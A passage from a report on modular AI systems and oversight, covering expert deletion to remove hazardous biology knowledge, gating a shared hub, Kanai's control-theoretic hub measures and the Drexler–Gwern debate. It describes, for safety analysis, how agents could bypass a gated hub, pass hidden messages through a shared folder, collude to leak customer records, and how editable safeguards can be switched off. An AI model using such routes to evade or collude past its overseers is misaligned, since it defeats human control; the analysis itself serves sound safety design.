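| Deletion and clean-up, new experts reattached for fine-tuning, then deleted again | 42.8% | 78.7% |

Before fine-tuning, the clean-up did more than the deletion, which mainly affected how much hazardous knowledge came back afterwards. Jin and colleagues emphasise the rise from 32.4 to 42.8 per cent, but that result requires the new experts to be attached during fine-tuning to take up any hazardous knowledge the model regains, and only the developer can attach them. The row that reaches 63.0 per cent is closer to what happens when someone downloads the public model and fine-tunes it. The fine-tuning data left out life-science material, so the model recovered this knowledge without anyone trying to restore it.

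According to the paper's abstract, deletion changed general knowledge scores by less than 3 points, but that figure compares the public model with the version that still has its new experts. Compared with the original model, the loss was 5.2 points, mostly in neighbouring subjects. Another of the models, Intern-S2, scored 68.2 per cent on biology and health questions after deletion and clean-up, against 85.8 per cent after clean-up alone. The gap on all other subjects was 1 point. That loss in biology and health might be acceptable to the developer of a public chatbot, but probably not to a medical school.

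Deleting the new experts from Intern-S2 reduced its hazardous-biology score from 79.4 to 64.3 per cent. In a control experiment, deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left the score almost unchanged at 78.9 per cent, which supports the claim that which experts are deleted matters. However, if a model's safeguards sit in a few identifiable parts, anyone able to edit the model can also switch them off.

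Forcing parts to separate can also change which inputs a system relies on. In Soligo and colleagues' obstacle worlds, the penalty that made the modules fully independent also made the networks rely more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles' positions.

### When blocking the hub blocks the behaviour

Suppose a purchasing system has one module that reads invoices and another that pays them. If the paying module receives information only from the hub, an operator can stop a payment by holding back the message about the invoice. If the paying module can also open the invoice folder, it can make the payment without the message. Blocking the hub therefore stops an action only if the module that performs it needs outside information and can get it only through the hub. Otherwise the system can keep working without the hub, as He and Wu's bypassing models did.

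Modules may also be less separate than their designers intended. Suppose a company runs several agents that are meant to work in isolation but share a folder for temporary files. The agents could leave one another messages there, using the folder as an unplanned blackboard. A gate on the approved channels would not stop these messages, and a system diagram would not show this route because it includes only the channels the designers intended.

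Broadcasts can also come too fast for a person to approve each one. AFGW, He and Wu's small language model, broadcasts four times for every word, so a 100-word answer involves 400 broadcasts. An automatic filter could keep up, but it would have to recognise harmful messages, which is hard if the modules use a private code. Even an accurate filter produces many false alarms when harmful messages are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are harmful, and the filter catches 99 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It misses one harmful message and flags 99 harmful and 999 harmless ones, which a person then has to sort.

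Closing the whole hub avoids the sorting but can disable the system, as it did when AFGW faced harder questions. Developers can also try to shape in advance what enters a hub, as counterfactual reflection training did with Claude's J-space, but this doesn't let an operator veto what enters.

For many systems, the better place for a veto is the last step before an action, such as sending a payment or running a program, and a monolithic agent has that step too. A hub adds an earlier checkpoint, where an operator may discover a plan before any module has acted on it. This checkpoint is useful to the extent that plans pass through the hub.

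### Influence is different from oversight

Engineers would like to measure how much of a system's activity a hub actually mediates. Kanai (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory*, offers a way to do this with control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time. Kanai, who earlier proposed the global latent workspace with VanRullen, treats a group of units as a candidate hub and everything else as its surroundings:

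z(next) = A × z + B × u

y = C × z

Here z is the candidate's internal state, u is the activity that reaches it from the other modules, and y is its effect on them. A describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, B describes how strongly inputs change it, and C describes how strongly it affects the other modules.

The receive capacity measures how strongly past inputs can drive the state, and the send capacity how strongly the state can affect later activity:

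receive = the sum over steps τ of Aᵗ × B × Bᵀ × (Aᵀ)ᵗ, with t = τ

send = the sum over steps τ of (Aᵀ)ᵗ × Cᵀ × C × Aᵗ, with t = τ

If a hub holds a single number, with A = 0.5, B = 2 and C = 1, its receive capacity over two steps is 2² + (0.5 × 2)² = 5 and its send capacity is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. The strength of the route into and out of the hub is the square root of their product, or 2.5.

A hub that holds several numbers can fail even if both capacities are large. It may receive along one internal direction and send along another, so that nothing it takes in comes out. Kanai therefore multiplies the potential capacity by an alignment score between 0 and 1. A further measure, effective dimension, estimates how many independent kinds of signal get through:

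effective dimension = exp(−the sum over all routes of pᵢ × log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is route i's share of the total strength. Four equal routes give 4. If one route has 97 per cent of the strength and three others have 1 per cent each, the result is about 1.2.

Kanai tested the measures on a simulated network of 64 units that contained a genuine hub of four units and several decoys.

| Group of four units | Potential capacity | Alignment | Effective dimension |
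|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine hub | 3.70 | 0.98 | 3.84 |
| Densely connected units with nearly identical links | 2.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two units that mostly receive and two that mostly send | 2.78 | 0.15 | 2.96 |

An index that combined these measures with the range of modules each group connected ranked the real hub first among all 635,376 possible groups of four. The densely connected decoy had many links, but they all carried roughly the same signal, so it could broadcast little more than a single changing quantity.

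These measures describe influence between parts of a system and don't include a human operator. The hub's inputs come from the other modules, and when Kanai estimated the model from recordings, he noted that a high receive capacity doesn't show that an experimenter could set those inputs independently. The calculation also covers only the influence that passes through the candidate hub, so a hub could score highly while the behaviour an operator wants to stop takes another route. The model doesn't explain how contents compete for entry or what directs attention, and an operator would probably want to adjust both.

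A high score doesn't always mean a system is well organised either. In a preliminary trial, Kanai applied the measures to brain recordings from four macaques, awake and under deep anaesthesia. With groups of four recording sites, anaesthesia roughly doubled the strength of mediation, while alignment fell by about 9%. The combined index also nearly doubled, so by that number alone the anaesthetised brains would seem to have the better hub.

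### From safe parts to a safe whole

The most ambitious promise is that people could build very capable systems from parts that are each limited enough to trust. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI could be a growing collection of services instead of a single agent with long-term goals. Developers already build AI by completing separate tasks, such as collecting data, designing a network and testing it. Automating those tasks would produce services that each have a defined job and a limited budget of time and resources, and some of these services would create new ones. For a large project, some services could propose plans, others could criticise them, and people could choose. Drexler thought developers could prevent services from colluding, partly by using systems that differ from one another and restricting what they can communicate.

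Gwern Branwen had already given reasons to doubt that such limits would last in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool AI only gives information or advice, and a person decides what to do with it. Gwern argues that because the person is slow and expensive, a company that lets the system act for itself will beat one that doesn't. Gwern also argues that a system that chooses its own actions learns faster than a tool that waits for instructions, because it can decide which data to gather, which experiment to run and which calculation to do next. Tools would therefore tend to become agents even if they started out limited.

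The two arguments are partly about different things. Drexler's is about how to divide the work, and Gwern's is about who decides the next step. A team of narrow modules can be an agent in Gwern's sense if its hub sets goals and starts actions without a person.

Recent agent systems give some support to each side. Bholani's small programs matched a standard agent while making far fewer model calls, which suggests that bounded parts can be more efficient when most steps are routine. CTM-AI's specialists did far better than one model on tasks with many tools, but Tran and Kiela found that a single model usually matched or beat teams with the same thinking budget. Salemi and colleagues got better results when helpers decided for themselves whether to respond, which fits Gwern's point about choice. These systems were tested on short tasks and scored for accuracy, so the results are weak evidence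 about which kind of system companies would choose after years of competition.

Drexler's safeguards against collusion also depend on how a system runs in practice. Agents that can all write to one folder may communicate even if they weren't designed to, and services built from copies of the same language model would differ from one another less than he recommended. His proposal might still work if communication were limited and the services were different enough, but someone would have to verify both in the running system.

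A system built from reliable modules can still be unreliable, because only some safety properties carry over from the parts to the whole. Spending limits do, since ten services that can each spend at most $100 can't spend more than $1,000 together. Secrecy does not carry over. Suppose one service can read customer records but can't send email, while another can send email but can't read records. Neither can leak a record alone, but if they share a hub, the first can post a record there and the second can email it out.

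Broadcast makes this worse, because every module receives every message. Roland and colleagues appeal to the security principle of least privilege, under which each part gets only the access its task requires. Full broadcast violates this principle by giving modules information they don't need. Engineers can limit which modules read which messages, as Salemi and colleagues did when they let only the main agent read the helpers' replies, but each restriction moves the design further from a global workspace.

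Parts that work alone can also interfere with one another. Roland and colleagues found that their virology module worked about equally well alone and with the three other modules switched on, even though they had never run all four together during training. LoRA adapters, small add-on networks that they had trained separately for the same domains, generally got worse when combined. Engineers would have to test each design for interference, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of modules. A system of ten modules has 1,013 possible combinations of two or more, and replacing one module changes 511 of them.
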